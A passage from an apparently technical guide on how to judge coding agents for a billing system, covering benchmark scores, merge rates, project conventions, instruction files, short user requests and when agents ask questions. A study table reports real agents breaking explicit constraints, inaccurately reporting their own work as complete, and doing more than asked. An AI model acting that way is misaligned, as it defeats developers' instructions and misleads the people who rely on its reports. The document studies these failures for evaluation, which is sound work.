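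The study also used a single harness and no model newer than September 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated it with 2026 models, as the essay *Are LLMs not getting better?* also points out. One maintainer's experience suggests that patches have improved. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, De Icaza (2026) estimates that AI plays some part in 80% of the pull requests to his terminal library. He writes that AI fixes have gone from plainly wrong to roughly right over the past year. Reviewers may still have plenty to correct in a roughly right fix.

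The closest substitute for a repeat is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, along with criteria for deciding whether a patch is fit to merge (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). A patch scores zero if it fails a blocker, a criterion that would stop a merge. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Tests, scripts and language models apply the criteria, so no maintainer reads the agents' patches.

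Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) reports October results for larger tasks with more blockers. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Grok 4.7, in third place, 28.6%. These scores are not merge rates, because a patch that clears every blocker can still lose marks on other criteria. Opus 5.5 must therefore have cleared the blockers on at least 45.5% of its attempts. Because Cognition set out to make the tasks demanding, the scores can't show whether METR's gap has narrowed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash ties with the leaders on DeepSWE but scores 19.3% here, which supports its lower ranking on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

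### Acceptance rates in live repositories

We can also learn what maintainers accept from the pull requests they receive. *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) collects 932,791 pull requests that OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened on GitHub. Gorinova and colleagues cite acceptance rates of 35% to 64% from the dataset's first release and contrast them with scores above 70% on Verified.

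Acceptance rates differ in other samples. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) counted 6,774 merged and 4,274 rejected pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). That is an acceptance rate of 61%, excluding pull requests that were still open. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports rates of 45% for Copilot, 66% for Claude Code, 67% for Cursor and a higher figure for Codex.

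It is tempting to treat these rates as the real-world counterpart of a resolve rate, but several kinds of selection affect them:

- **Developers choose what to submit.** They decide which jobs to give an agent, and can discard a bad attempt before anyone else sees it.
- **The mix of work differs.** Maintainers accept documentation changes more often than new features and bug fixes.
- **The periods differ.** According to *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026), the data cover 13 active weeks for Cursor and 32 for Devin, so the rates partly reflect when and where people used each agent.
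- **A rejection may have little to do with the code.** Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, cites an analysis in which most rejected pull requests were duplicates, had failing builds or tests, or had lost their reviewer's attention.
- **Some maintainers object to AI itself.** Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, found that maintainers usually gave no reason for flagging or closing these pull requests. The reasons they did give ranged from broken builds to "looks AI to me".

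Often the change gets no independent review. A pull request from Codex, Cursor or Claude Code appears under the name of the person who ran the agent, and that person may also be able to merge it. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that only 39.7% of the agent pull requests in AIDev's curated subset received a review or comment from another account.

*Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of fixes for slow code, illustrates how much this can distort a comparison with human work:

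| | Agent fixes | Human fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Merged | 41% | 80% |
| Merged by someone other than the author | 39% | 35% |
| Merged after a reviewer approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged without approval | 12% | 61% |

Other people merged similar shares of the human and agent fixes. The overall merge rate was twice as high for human fixes mainly because people often merged their own. Of all the human fixes, 35% were merged by someone else and 45% by the people who wrote them, for a total of 80%. The self-merged share was about 2% for the agents. Reviewers did approve fewer of the agents' fixes, about 35% compared with just over half of the human ones.

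A merge doesn't prove that the code is good, either. Of 30 merged fixes measured in the same study, nine gave no significant speed-up or made the code slower. Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, followed merged pull requests from the AIDev projects and found that the odds of needing a later fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for humans'. If 10% of human pull requests needed a fix, about 15% of agent pull requests would.

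Most of this work predates the current models. The curated subset ends in July 2025, so the billing team can't use its rates to choose between two agents of late 2026. The rates are more useful as a warning that a high merge rate in the team's own records means little if the engineers who run the agent also approve its changes.

### What tests cannot see

A test calls some code and compares the result with an expected one, so two programs that return the same result will both pass or both fail, even if they are built differently.

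A change can pass every test and still duplicate a helper the project already has. Suppose the billing system rounds amounts with a function called `round_money`, and an agent writes a second function that does the same thing. If someone later changes the rounding rule in only one of them, some invoices come out a cent wrong. Farrag describes a real case from Phoenix, an open-source project. An agent had written documentation around one function, and a reviewer pointed out that people more commonly use another, which already existed in a file the agent hadn't touched.

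Farrag examined 92,042 review comments on agent pull requests and found that at least 6.5% pointed to existing code outside the change. The odds of such a comment rose by about a third for each tenfold increase in the number of code files. Human pull requests in the same projects showed a similar pattern. Overlooking existing code therefore seems to be a general problem in large codebases, and reviewers in an old billing system should expect it from any contributor.

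**Misplaced abstractions.** One FrontierCode task asks for a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints the prefix "warning:" and sends the message to the program's error output. The agent has to use it for every warning in a C++ project. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. Users see the same text, but if someone later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to write to a file, only the first line of these warnings will go there.

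The developer who wrote the task made this a blocker. Another maintainer might have merged the patch and tidied it up afterwards, so a score based on such criteria reflects the standards of the developers who wrote the tasks.

In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) looked for unneeded changes in 7,660 passing patches from 18 models on Verified and DeepSWE. They removed each block of changed lines in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed.

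On Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developers had. Most of the extra edits were tests (61%) and documentation (13%), which a reviewer may welcome. On average, 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded, compared with 14% of the developers'. Under a stricter check, the agents had the larger share, but that check favours the developers because it counts a block as needed if it matches the behaviour of the developer's patch. Agents and developers therefore seem to write roughly similar shares of unneeded code on these tasks, and the length of a patch is a poor guide to how much of it is unneeded.

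The resolve rate also doesn't show whether a change fits the project. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of the tasks, but Gemini left an average of 1.23 unneeded blocks of code per task, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet. Reviewers can't dismiss these blocks as harmless, because 89% of those the researchers probed changed how the program behaves.

The `LOG_WARNING()` task's instructions also require contributors to run a formatting command, write shell tests in a portable dialect, and register new tests in a build file. A patch can break each of these process rules and still print the right warnings. In the billing system, a similar rule might require a changelog entry whenever a tax calculation changes. The hidden tests would pass without the entry, but an accountant might need it later.

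### Where a project keeps its conventions

A reviewer who finds a broken convention should ask whether the agent could have known about it. That depends on where the convention is recorded:

| Where the convention is | Example from the billing system | What to expect of an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Written down | The contributor guide requires a changelog entry for each tax change | It reads the guide and follows it |
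| Inferable from nearby code | Every module rounds amounts with `round_money` | It looks at similar code before writing its own |
| In people's heads | Invoices from before 2022 keep the old rounding, because an auditor has already approved them | It can't know, though it may notice a risk and ask |

An agent that leaves out the changelog entry has ignored an instruction, and one that writes its own rounding function hasn't searched the codebase well enough. Changing the old invoices is a more serious mistake than either, but we learn little about the agent from it, since a new employee would probably do the same.

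Specific Labs and ExpertCrowd-SWE both let a task depend on unstated details only if an agent could discover them. This rule makes the verdicts fairer, but it also excludes knowledge that only a project's staff have, which could account for much of the difficulty of working on a ten-year-old system.

Few benchmarks score conventions separately. FrontierCode gives agents the project's written guidelines and checks the code's style as well as its behaviour, but its published score combines everything, so a reader can't tell how often a model broke a written rule. *SWE Atlas* (2026) includes test-writing tasks in which a language model judges whether the agent put its tests in the right place, used the project's test framework and reused local helper functions. These judgements don't affect the final score, which depends only on whether the tests work and cover enough.

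### Do instruction files help?

A project can write down its unwritten conventions for coding agents. Many projects now have a file called `AGENTS.md`, or something similar, that agents read before they start. It typically describes the project's structure and conventions.

The experiments so far are not very encouraging. Farrag cites two from 2026. Gloaguen and colleagues found that such files barely changed success on benchmark tasks and made runs more expensive. Arabat and Sayagh found that adding one raised the merge rate in some projects and lowered it in others.

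The first result doesn't show that the files are useless, because hidden tests rarely check whether a change follows the project's conventions. An agent could follow those conventions much better without solving any more tasks. The merge rate is closer to what a team cares about, and the mixed results there suggest that the effect depends on the file's content or on the project. The billing team should therefore test its own file by running the same requests with and without it and having reviewers judge both sets of patches.

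In *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, Huang, Du and Lan (2026) tested more specific instructions that describe how one developer likes to work. They wrote these as skills, which are text files of reusable guidance that the harness adds to the agent's prompt. Of 8,866 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents, they could recreate the code and conditions for only 206, from 13 developers. They used a language model to write a skill for each developer from 80% of that person's sessions, and kept the remaining 42 sessions as tests.

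In each test, the agent received the developer's original first request. A simulated user, a language model playing the developer, then asked for whatever was still missing. Another model scored the result out of 100. The researchers repeated the experiment with five random splits of the sessions, which gave 210 replays for each kind of skill:

| Skill given to the agent | Average score | Replays in which the simulated user asked for more |
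|---|---|---|
| None | 65.3 | 24.8% |
| The developer's own | 67.6 | 31.0% |
| Another developer's | 67.8 | 27.6% |
| One general skill, from all developers | 68.4 | 30.0% |

A developer's own skill worked no better than another developer's. Only the general skill scored significantly higher than no skill, and it did just as well when the researchers left out the sessions of the developer being tested. None of the skills reduced the number of replays in which the simulated user had to ask for more.

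The researchers also tested personal skills with eight pairs of models, in which one model wrote the skill and the other used it. The average score rose for six pairs, but only one gain was statistically significant. If personal skills had no effect, eight independent comparisons would produce at least one significant difference about a third of the time.

The results were more promising for developers who repeat similar work. On the 12 test sessions with at least six related sessions in the developer's history, the personal skill raised the score by about ten points over no skill and nearly six over the general skill. The researchers picked out this small group in a single split, so the effect needs a larger study.

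These skills mainly covered habits such as how a developer communicates and follows up. The researchers deliberately excluded assumptions about languages and frameworks, and commands that work only in one environment. The billing team therefore can't learn much from the study about an instruction file that names `round_money`, but the results do suggest starting with one good shared file before writing a separate one for each engineer.

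### Private company code

A model may have learned a public project's conventions in training. Specific Labs' Real-SWE, which is unrelated to the academic benchmark RealSWE, avoids this by using code that companies have never published. In one of its ten tasks, a company's invoices are going out without tax, and the agent has to make each business on the platform charge the right amount of tax.

The request mentions several rules in passing. Some businesses set their own tax rate, others rely on an outside tax service, and some collect no tax. Exempt customers never pay tax. If the tax service rejects an address, the system must report the problem and still issue the invoice. The agent has to find out from the code and connected services how the company records all this. Other tasks give the agent access to tools such as Slack and Google Drive, where companies often keep information that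 isn't in the repository.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored highest, completing 31 of 80 runs (38.8%). GPT-6 Astra in Codex completed 27, and GPT-5.6 Sol came last with 13. Because these runs repeat the same ten tasks, the margin of error on Fable's score could approach ±30 points, so a lead of four runs is far too small a basis for choosing between the top two.

Specific Labs is also a vendor, and outsiders can't inspect the private tasks for faulty tests. Its results are a reasonable warning that current agents often fail on company systems of this kind, but they measure whether the change behaves as required, not whether the company's engineers would have merged it.

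### A review sheet for a passing patch

The billing team can apply these checks to patches that have already passed its tests. Reviewers should not know which agent wrote a patch, and should sometimes receive an old human patch without being told. If they accept only 70% of the human patches, the team knows how strict its reviewers are.

The questions below combine FrontierCode's criteria with the evidence on duplicated and excess code. The example is a patch for rounding errors on credit notes, which the company issues when it reduces an invoice.

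| Question | How to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Does the patch fix the whole problem? | Try nearby inputs, and look for the same fault in similar code | Credit notes are right, but refunds have the same error |
| Do the agent's new tests detect the fault? | Run them on the old code, where they should fail | They fail, as they should |
| Is every block of code needed? | Ask the agent to justify each one, remove those it can't, and rerun the tests | An unrelated currency check can go |
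| Does the project already have this code? | Search for existing functions before reading the new ones | The new `round_cents` repeats `round_money` |
| Is the new code in the right place? | Compare it with two similar features | The rounding is in the web page, but belongs in the invoice module |
| Does the patch follow the written rules? | Go through the contributor guide and run the formatter | The changelog entry is missing |
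| Does it break an unwritten rule? | Ask whoever knows that part of the system | It would change invoices from before 2022 |

Asking the agent to justify its code is easy but incomplete. When Goel and colleagues tried it, about two-thirds of the blocks that the models agreed to remove were unneeded, but the models found only about a third of all the unneeded code. The removals also broke 1.8% of the patches, so the reviewer has to rerun the tests.

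The reviewer marks each problem as a blocker or a minor fault, then records a decision, the main reason for it, and the minutes spent on review and correction. The reviewer sends the credit-note patch back to the agent because it misses refunds and duplicates `round_money`. The reviewer records that the patch would have changed the old invoices, but doesn't count this against the agent. Before the next attempt, the reviewer adds the rule to `AGENTS.md`.

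## Comparing real requests with benchmark task descriptions

Members of the billing team usually request a change in a sentence or two, and reviewers compare each patch with that request. Benchmark descriptions give the agent much more detail. If agents depend on that detail, their public scores overstate how well they would do on the team's work. Recordings of real sessions show what people ask for and what they leave out, and one experiment measures how far scores fall when benchmark descriptions leave out the same things.

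### What people ask coding agents to do

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public GitHub repositories. Each session includes a developer's conversation with a coding agent and the agent's commands and edits. The developers had installed Entire, a tool that saves these records and links them to commits. The latest release, from September 2026, contains more than 229,000 user messages, and about 69% of its sessions come from Claude Code.

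A language model sorted the messages by their main purpose:

| Purpose of the message | Share |
|---|---|
| Understand existing code or behaviour | 18.2% |
| Use Git, for example to commit or merge | 12.6% |
| Create new code | 12.1% |
| Debug | 12.1% |
| Refactor code, write tests or connect systems | 13.5% together |
| Other | 31.5% |

The last row is large partly because the model labeled each message without the surrounding conversation, and a reply such as "yes, do that" has no clear purpose on its own. The model's labels matched those of human annotators on 76 of 100 test messages. Understanding code is far enough ahead to be the most common specific request, but the order of the next three rows could easily be wrong.

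Benchmarks cover only part of what users ask coding agents to do. In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) found that new features and bug fixes make up 93.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-chat, creating code and debugging account for 24.2% of messages. But counting messages understates coding's share of the work, because agents spent a mean of 6.3 minutes on requests to create, refactor or connect code and 3.5 minutes on requests to explain or test it.

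The mix of requests also depends on who is asking. Slinko and his coauthors at JetBrains, which makes code editors, studied 4,782 sessions from its users. Bug fixes made up 25.9% of the messages and new features 18.9%. In the longer sessions, only 6.1% of messages asked how the project's code works. When they applied their own categories to SWE-chat, running commands and planning were the most common. So the finding that people mostly ask agents to explain code holds for one group of users and one set of categories.

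### Corrections and discarded code

Baumann and colleagues also sorted sessions by how the user behaved. "Expert nitpickers" keep the same goal and make precise corrections, "vague requesters" leave most decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" switch goals partway through. Expert nitpickers are the most common type, even in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code. Someone who begins with a short request may therefore care about the details and supply them later.

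In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back on the agent's work in 45.7% of turns and interrupted it in another 4.5%, about half of all turns in total. Pushback includes corrections, rejections and reports that something doesn't work. Some of it isn't the agent's fault, because changing the requirements halfway through also counts as a correction. The labels are also rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with people on 79 of 100 messages about whether there was any pushback.

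Of the code that agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in commits, and users deleted most of the rest before committing. The figure was 44.3% in the first release, in April, but agents may not have improved that much in five months, because the sample also changed. The number of repositories more than tripled, and Claude Code's share of sessions fell from 85% to 69%.

The 59.4% figure is a survival rate, not a success rate, because a user may delete working code after choosing another design or commit faulty code without noticing. It also covers fewer than half of the sessions, because the researchers could not match the others to commits cleanly. If a user abandons a session's output entirely, the dataset does not include its log, so the true survival rate is probably lower.

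All these figures describe open-source developers who adopted a new tool early and agreed to publish their conversations. About 16% of the sessions come from Entire's own repository. The data include no company's private code, and a team with a ten-year-old billing system may ask for different things and accept different answers.

### What real requests leave out

Kim, Gwon and colleagues (2026), in *RealSWE*, compared the information in real requests with the information in benchmark descriptions. They used the first release of SWE-chat and proceeded as follows:

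1. They took the first request from each session and kept the 1,589 that asked for new code or for help with a bug.
2. They removed 871 that the user had probably not written, such as text inserted by a tool. This left 718.
3. They took 1,229 task descriptions from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, leaving out two tasks that were neither bug fixes nor feature requests.
4. They had GPT-5.4 mark the kinds of information in each text, using categories based on GitHub's templates for issues.

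The examples below show how each kind of information might look in a request about the billing system.

| Type of request | Information | Example | Real requests | Benchmark descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fix | Problem | "Credit notes are a cent off" | 99.8% | 100% |
| | Desired behaviour | "Round each line, then add them up" | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| | Steps to reproduce | "Credit invoice 1042 in full" | 8.9% | 66.9% |
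| | Environment | "Python 3.11 on the test server" | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| | Anything else | "A customer reported this on Monday" | 26.9% | 47.8% |
| Feature | Requested feature | "Add a PDF export" | 99.7% | 100% |
| | Motivation | "The auditors can't open our files" | 8.9% | 96.1% |
| | Anything else | "See last year's discussion" | 29.6% | 53.4% |

In 88% of real requests, the user states only the problem or the requested feature, sometimes with a detail from the "anything else" category. Only 7% of benchmark descriptions are that sparse. People checked a sample of the labels for real requests and found 93.2% fully appropriate, so labelling errors can't explain such a large gap.

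The 88% figure covers only what people type, and the agent may have more information than that. Kim and colleagues removed 871 of the original 1,589 requests. Of those, 523, a third of the original set, were plans that Claude Code had written in its planning mode. In those cases, the agent started coding with a much more detailed specification than a typical user would type. An agent may also get information from an instruction file or from later messages.

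Real requests vary in length. Those in the RealSWE sample average 1,427 characters, perhaps because some users paste in long error messages. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives a median of 1,185 characters for the descriptions in Verified. In the JetBrains sessions, the first message averages only 31 words. *Programming by Chat* (2026), a study of 11,579 sessions in code editors, found that developers tend to report symptoms and error output and leave the agent to find the cause. A long request can therefore include a full error log without specifying what the program should do instead.

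### The same tasks with less information

Kim and colleagues rewrote benchmark tasks in the style of the real requests to measure the effect on scores. They used a model to divide each description into the categories above without changing its wording, so that they could remove one kind of information at a time. This required descriptions that contained every category. They found 302, and added environment details to another 101 bug reports that lacked only those. They then removed 22 tasks that the model had divided badly, which left 381 (192 bug fixes and 189 feature requests).

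GPT-5.4 then rewrote the text in the casual, direct style of most SWE-chat users, keeping code and error messages intact. About three-quarters of the final requests describe only the problem or feature, and the rest add something from the "anything else" category. The repository, the gold patch and the hidden tests stay the same, so a change in the resolve rate must come from the request or from chance.

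Seven models attempted every task three times with each version of the request, using mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | Original description | Realistic request | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% | −5.4 |
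| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% | −4.0 |

Every model did worse with the realistic requests, by 6.4 points on average. Scores fell by 9.1 points on bug fixes and 3.7 on feature requests.

The ranking also changed, with MiMo V2.5 Pro rising from fourth place to second, ahead of Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. These three models were within one point of one another on the original descriptions, so a small change was enough to reorder them. MiMo gained only 1.5 points on Qwen in average score. When the researchers counted a task as solved if at least two of the three attempts passed, MiMo gained 3.7 points on Qwen, with an interval from 0.7 to 7.3. However, they chose this pair of models from many possible pairs, which makes the result less convincing. Readers can reasonably expect close rankings to change when requests get shorter, but this experiment doesn't establish that MiMo handles short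 requests better than Qwen.

### Which details make the difference

With four of the models, Kim and colleagues removed information from the bug reports step by step. Rewriting the reports in a casual style while keeping all their content made no difference on average. Removing the additional details, the environment and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered scores by 1.8 points in total. Then removing the desired behaviour lowered them by another 8.0 points, a statistically significant loss for all four models.

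Nearly all of the fall on bug fixes therefore came from one kind of information, which only about one in twenty real bug reports contains. Steps to reproduce a bug may matter so little because an agent can often work them out from the problem and run the code itself. It is harder to work out what the program should do when several behaviours would be reasonable.

For feature requests, stating the motivation added 3.4 points on average. The gain was 7.1 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash. For the other three models it was at most 2.8 points, which could be due to chance. Style had no significant effect here either.

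The number of messages also seems to matter less than their content. Slinko and colleagues split each of 700 SWE-bench Pro task descriptions into three messages without removing any requirements. The agents worked more slowly and their costs roughly doubled, but the resolve rate did not change consistently.

These results suggest that the billing team could improve its requests with little effort. Someone who reports that credit notes are a cent off can also say that the system should round each line before calculating the total. The agent then doesn't have to choose between rounding the lines and rounding the total.

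### Does the fall measure misread intent?

Kim and colleagues conclude that conventional leaderboard scores overestimate how well agents perform on realistic requests. Scores do fall on such requests, but the drop doesn't measure how often an agent misunderstood what a user wanted.

When a task description is shortened, the hidden tests still accept only the behaviour the original asked for. Suppose the original says that credit notes should round each line, and the short version says only that they are a cent off. An agent that rounds the total may have made a reasonable choice, but it will fail the test, and the score will count its patch the same as one no user would accept.

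This problem is probably common in the SWE-bench Pro tasks, whose descriptions include a list of requirements based on the tests. The researchers combined those requirements with the rest of the description before dividing it up. If a requirement for a bug fix counted as desired behaviour, the short request left it out, but the tests still checked for it. Agents also received the interface section, so they did not have to guess function names.

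The short version of a feature request still includes the desired behaviour, because that behaviour is part of the feature itself. This could explain why scores fell less on feature requests. But the two types are hard to tell apart. Kim and colleagues classify 43% of Pro tasks as features, while Slinko and colleagues classify 55%.

*Longtail-SWE* (2026) describes the opposite change, in which a task description was lengthened to match its tests. The original 68-word description asked the agent to support merging a certain kind of statistical summary. The tests also checked which value to keep when two summaries conflict, how to handle missing entries, and when to issue a warning. The benchmark's builders judged that nobody could reliably infer these choices, so they expanded the description to 401 words and kept the tests the same. Shortening a description without changing its tests can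 bring back this problem, because the tests may check choices that the description no longer specifies.

Even full descriptions can leave out details that the hidden tests require, as OpenAI's audits found. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives another example, django-16667, whose hidden test requires a return value that the description doesn't mention.

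To find out how much of the 6.4 points comes from unfair grading, someone would have to read the patches that failed only with the short request and decide whether each was a reasonable response to it. Kim and colleagues report no such review. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing benchmarks, offers a quicker check by counting how many different models implement an unstated behaviour. If most do, a reader can probably infer the behaviour from the request, but if few do, the description may be at fault. The check can be wrong because models can share a misreading.

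Other benchmarks avoid the problem by designing the grading to fit the request. *InfraDev* (2026), a benchmark of AI infrastructure tasks, found that grading became reliable only when the hidden tests and the prompt were written together. For open-ended requests, *sudo L7* (2026) replaces the single hidden test suite with a list of criteria about the outcome (a median of 22 per task). This allows different solutions, though someone still has to decide which criteria are fair.

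### How far the result applies

Unfair grading makes the effect of short requests look too large, and the choice of tasks may do the same. All 381 descriptions contained every kind of information that the researchers wanted to remove. Less would have been removed from a description that never mentioned the desired behaviour. The selected tasks were also harder than the rest, with DeepSeek V4 Pro solving 53.9% of them and 63.0% of the others.

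People also choose how much to write. A developer may send one line because the job is simple, the repository makes the answer obvious, or they plan to correct the first attempt. RealSWE uses equally short descriptions for tasks that someone thought needed a longer explanation, and the agent gets no follow-up message.

Memorisation could have the opposite effect, because a model that can reproduce the original fix doesn't need a description of the desired behaviour. Weak tests could also fail to catch a solution based on a misunderstanding of the task.

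Kim and colleagues did not test the strongest models available, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5. These models' scores might fall less, but researchers would need new tasks to tell whether the models had inferred the missing details or remembered the fixes.

An average fall of 6.4 points is also modest. It amounts to about 24 of the 381 tasks, and the models kept roughly 86% of their original scores. One of the models that Liu and Han tested on SWE-bench Verified lost 9.2 points from a change of harness alone. The gap was much larger, about 24 points, when METR's maintainers judged patches by whether they would merge them. The billing team has good reason to expect somewhat lower success with brief requests, but not to think that agents can handle only long ones.

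### What users object to in real sessions

RealSWE shows how missing information affects test results, but it has no users who could object. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for user objections in 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 repositories. About 28% of these sessions come from the first release of SWE-chat. The rest come from SpecStory, a tool that exports conversations from code editors and command-line agents.

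The researchers use "misalignment" to mean a breakdown between developer and agent that becomes visible when the developer corrects the agent or pushes back. GPT-5.4 read each whole session, since a complaint may refer to an instruction from several messages earlier, and recorded each breakdown as an episode with supporting quotations. In a second pass, the model discarded episodes that the quotations did not support, such as those where only the model, not the developer, seemed to object, reducing the total from 29,896 to 16,118. Two human experts reviewed 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

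| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | It turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| It misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | It built the wrong kind of page navigation |
| It reported its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | It called a feature complete, but a database column was missing |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | It added a test that expected the wrong year |
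| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | It blamed an outdated configuration for errors in the current code |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | It changed a slide's shape when asked why the slide was landscape |
| It ran faulty commands | 2.87% | It used syntax that the command line did not support |

The shares add up to more than 100% because about 30% of episodes have more than one label.

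The page-navigation example shows how an agent can misread a brief request. A developer working on a page of popular memes asked, "could we paginate?" The agent added infinite scroll, which loads more items as the user moves down the page, and called it pagination. The developer then asked how to get to the next page. Both designs divide a long list into smaller parts, but the developer seems to have wanted page controls. A hidden test for page controls would have failed the agent's version, and in this case that result would have matched the user's view.

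Gaps in the developer's instructions contributed to 44% of the episodes of misread intent, but to only 15% of all episodes. Failure to follow a clear instruction was a more common cause, at 36% of all episodes, and more detailed requests would not have prevented those failures. So when the billing team tries out an agent, it should check both whether the agent fills in gaps in a request and whether it obeys the request's limits.

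These percentages are shares of the recorded episodes, not measures of how often an agent fails. Broken constraints make up a larger share of episodes in command-line sessions (49%) than in code editors (32%), but they occur less often per user message. The command line had only about 5 episodes per 100 user messages, compared with 13 in editors, which works out to roughly 2.5 broken constraints per 100 messages on the command line and 4.3 in editors.

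The definition of a breakdown matters even more. More than two-thirds of the command-line sessions come from SWE-chat. Baumann and colleagues reported pushback in 41% of turns in the first release of that dataset, while Tang and colleagues found about 5 breakdown episodes per 100 messages. Baumann and colleagues count every message that resists or redirects the agent, whereas Tang and colleagues discard weakly supported cases and count several complaints about the same problem as one episode. Neither figure is a fair estimate of how often an agent misunderstands a request.

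Both counts also miss failures that users don't mention. A developer may quietly fix a small error, discard a patch or stop using the agent. Tang and colleagues expect this to hide some kinds of failure more than others, since a developer can fix a small coding error in an editor faster than they can complain about it. A billing team that relied only on chat logs would also miss these corrections.

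### One benchmark description as a short request

The Verified task sphinx-7440 comes from an issue about glossaries in Sphinx, the documentation program. In *glossary duplicate term with a different case*, williamdes (2020) reports that Sphinx treats `mysql` as a duplicate term and stops with an error. The issue includes the full warning and the commands to download and build the affected documentation. Its "Expected behavior" section contains the line "MySQL != mysql term right ?"

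RealSWE's version drops the commands and the expected behaviour. It asks the agent to fix the duplicate-term error caused by different casing, and includes the warning. A user in a hurry might write even less:

> sphinx says mysql is a duplicate glossary term, there's also MySQL. fix it

The agent now has to answer several questions for itself:

| What the agent must infer | Answer in the original issue | Where else it could look |
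|---|---|---|
| Are `MySQL` and `mysql` separate terms? | Probably yes, though the user asks for confirmation | Sphinx's documentation and existing tests |
| Should two entries with exactly the same spelling still cause a warning? | Not stated | The purpose of the existing check, which suggests yes |
| If the glossary has only `MySQL`, should a link to `mysql` still work? | Not stated | The code that handles links, and tests for it |
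| How can it reproduce the error? | Commands to build the affected documentation | A small test glossary with both spellings |

The short request makes the first question harder. An agent could stop the error by treating the spellings as separate terms or by merging the two entries, and williamdes seems to want the first. An agent can easily reproduce the error without the original commands, which fits the finding that such details add little on average.

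The question about links is hard to answer with either version. Making all glossary terms case-sensitive would remove the duplicate warning but could break links in other people's documentation. The agent should check whether existing behaviour answers the question and, if not, ask the user before changing how links work.

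## Testing whether an agent recovers what the user left unsaid

The short glossary request in Sphinx didn't specify whether a link to `mysql` should still reach an entry spelled `MySQL`. An agent can look for the answer in the repository, ask the user, or choose an answer and say so in its report. Many benchmarks limit these options. The prompt in *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) tells the agent that there is no user to ask, that it should use its own judgment to resolve ambiguity, and that it doesn't have to write a report. An agent gets no credit there for stating its assumptions, although a reviewer would want to know them.

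### Look it up, ask, or assume

Searching the repository should nearly always come first, because it costs only the agent's time. A question costs a person's time. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a study of missing information in long tasks, list three costs: the question interrupts someone, the work waits for the reply, and too many questions make people trust the agent less. They would have an agent ask when the expected value of the answer exceeds these costs, but leave the formula to future work. A simple version compares the cost of a question with the cost of guessing:

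`expected cost of guessing = chance that the guess is wrong × cost of a wrong guess`

In the credit-note example, the agent has to choose between rounding each line and rounding the total. Suppose a question takes five minutes of a colleague's time, and a wrong guess takes 40 minutes to find and correct. Asking then saves time on average if the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/40, or 12.5%.

| Situation | Chance of a wrong guess | Cost of a wrong guess | Expected cost of guessing | Cheaper choice |
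|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent guesses without searching or saying so | 30% | 40 min | 12 min | Ask |
| It states the assumption at the top of its report | 30% | 10 min | 3 min | Assume and say so |
| It first finds that invoices round each line | 5% | 40 min | 2 min | Assume, and still say so |
| The same, but customers get the notes before anyone checks them | 5% | 600 min | 30 min | Ask |

If the agent states its assumption, a wrong guess wastes less time because the reviewer doesn't have to discover it in the code. The last row shows why even an agent that is 95% sure should sometimes ask.

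The figures in the table apply only if the colleague knows the answer. If the chance that the colleague knows is only one in three, a question in the first situation saves four minutes on average but takes five, so the agent should guess and say that it guessed.

Agents seldom ask for clarification in practice. They did so only 1–2% of the time in the SWE-chat recordings, according to *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026). They may be asking too little, or they may usually find what they need in the code. To tell the difference, a test has to remove information the agent needs and give the agent someone to ask.

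### Three tests that remove information

LHAW, Dialogue-SWEBench and an earlier benchmark from *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) all test whether an agent recovers what the user left unsaid. In each, a simulated user answers the agent's questions.

| | Ambig-SWE | LHAW | Dialogue-SWEBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 500 from SWE-bench Verified | 285 variants: 100 from SWE-bench Pro, the rest from two benchmarks of office work and tool use | 500 from SWE-bench Verified |
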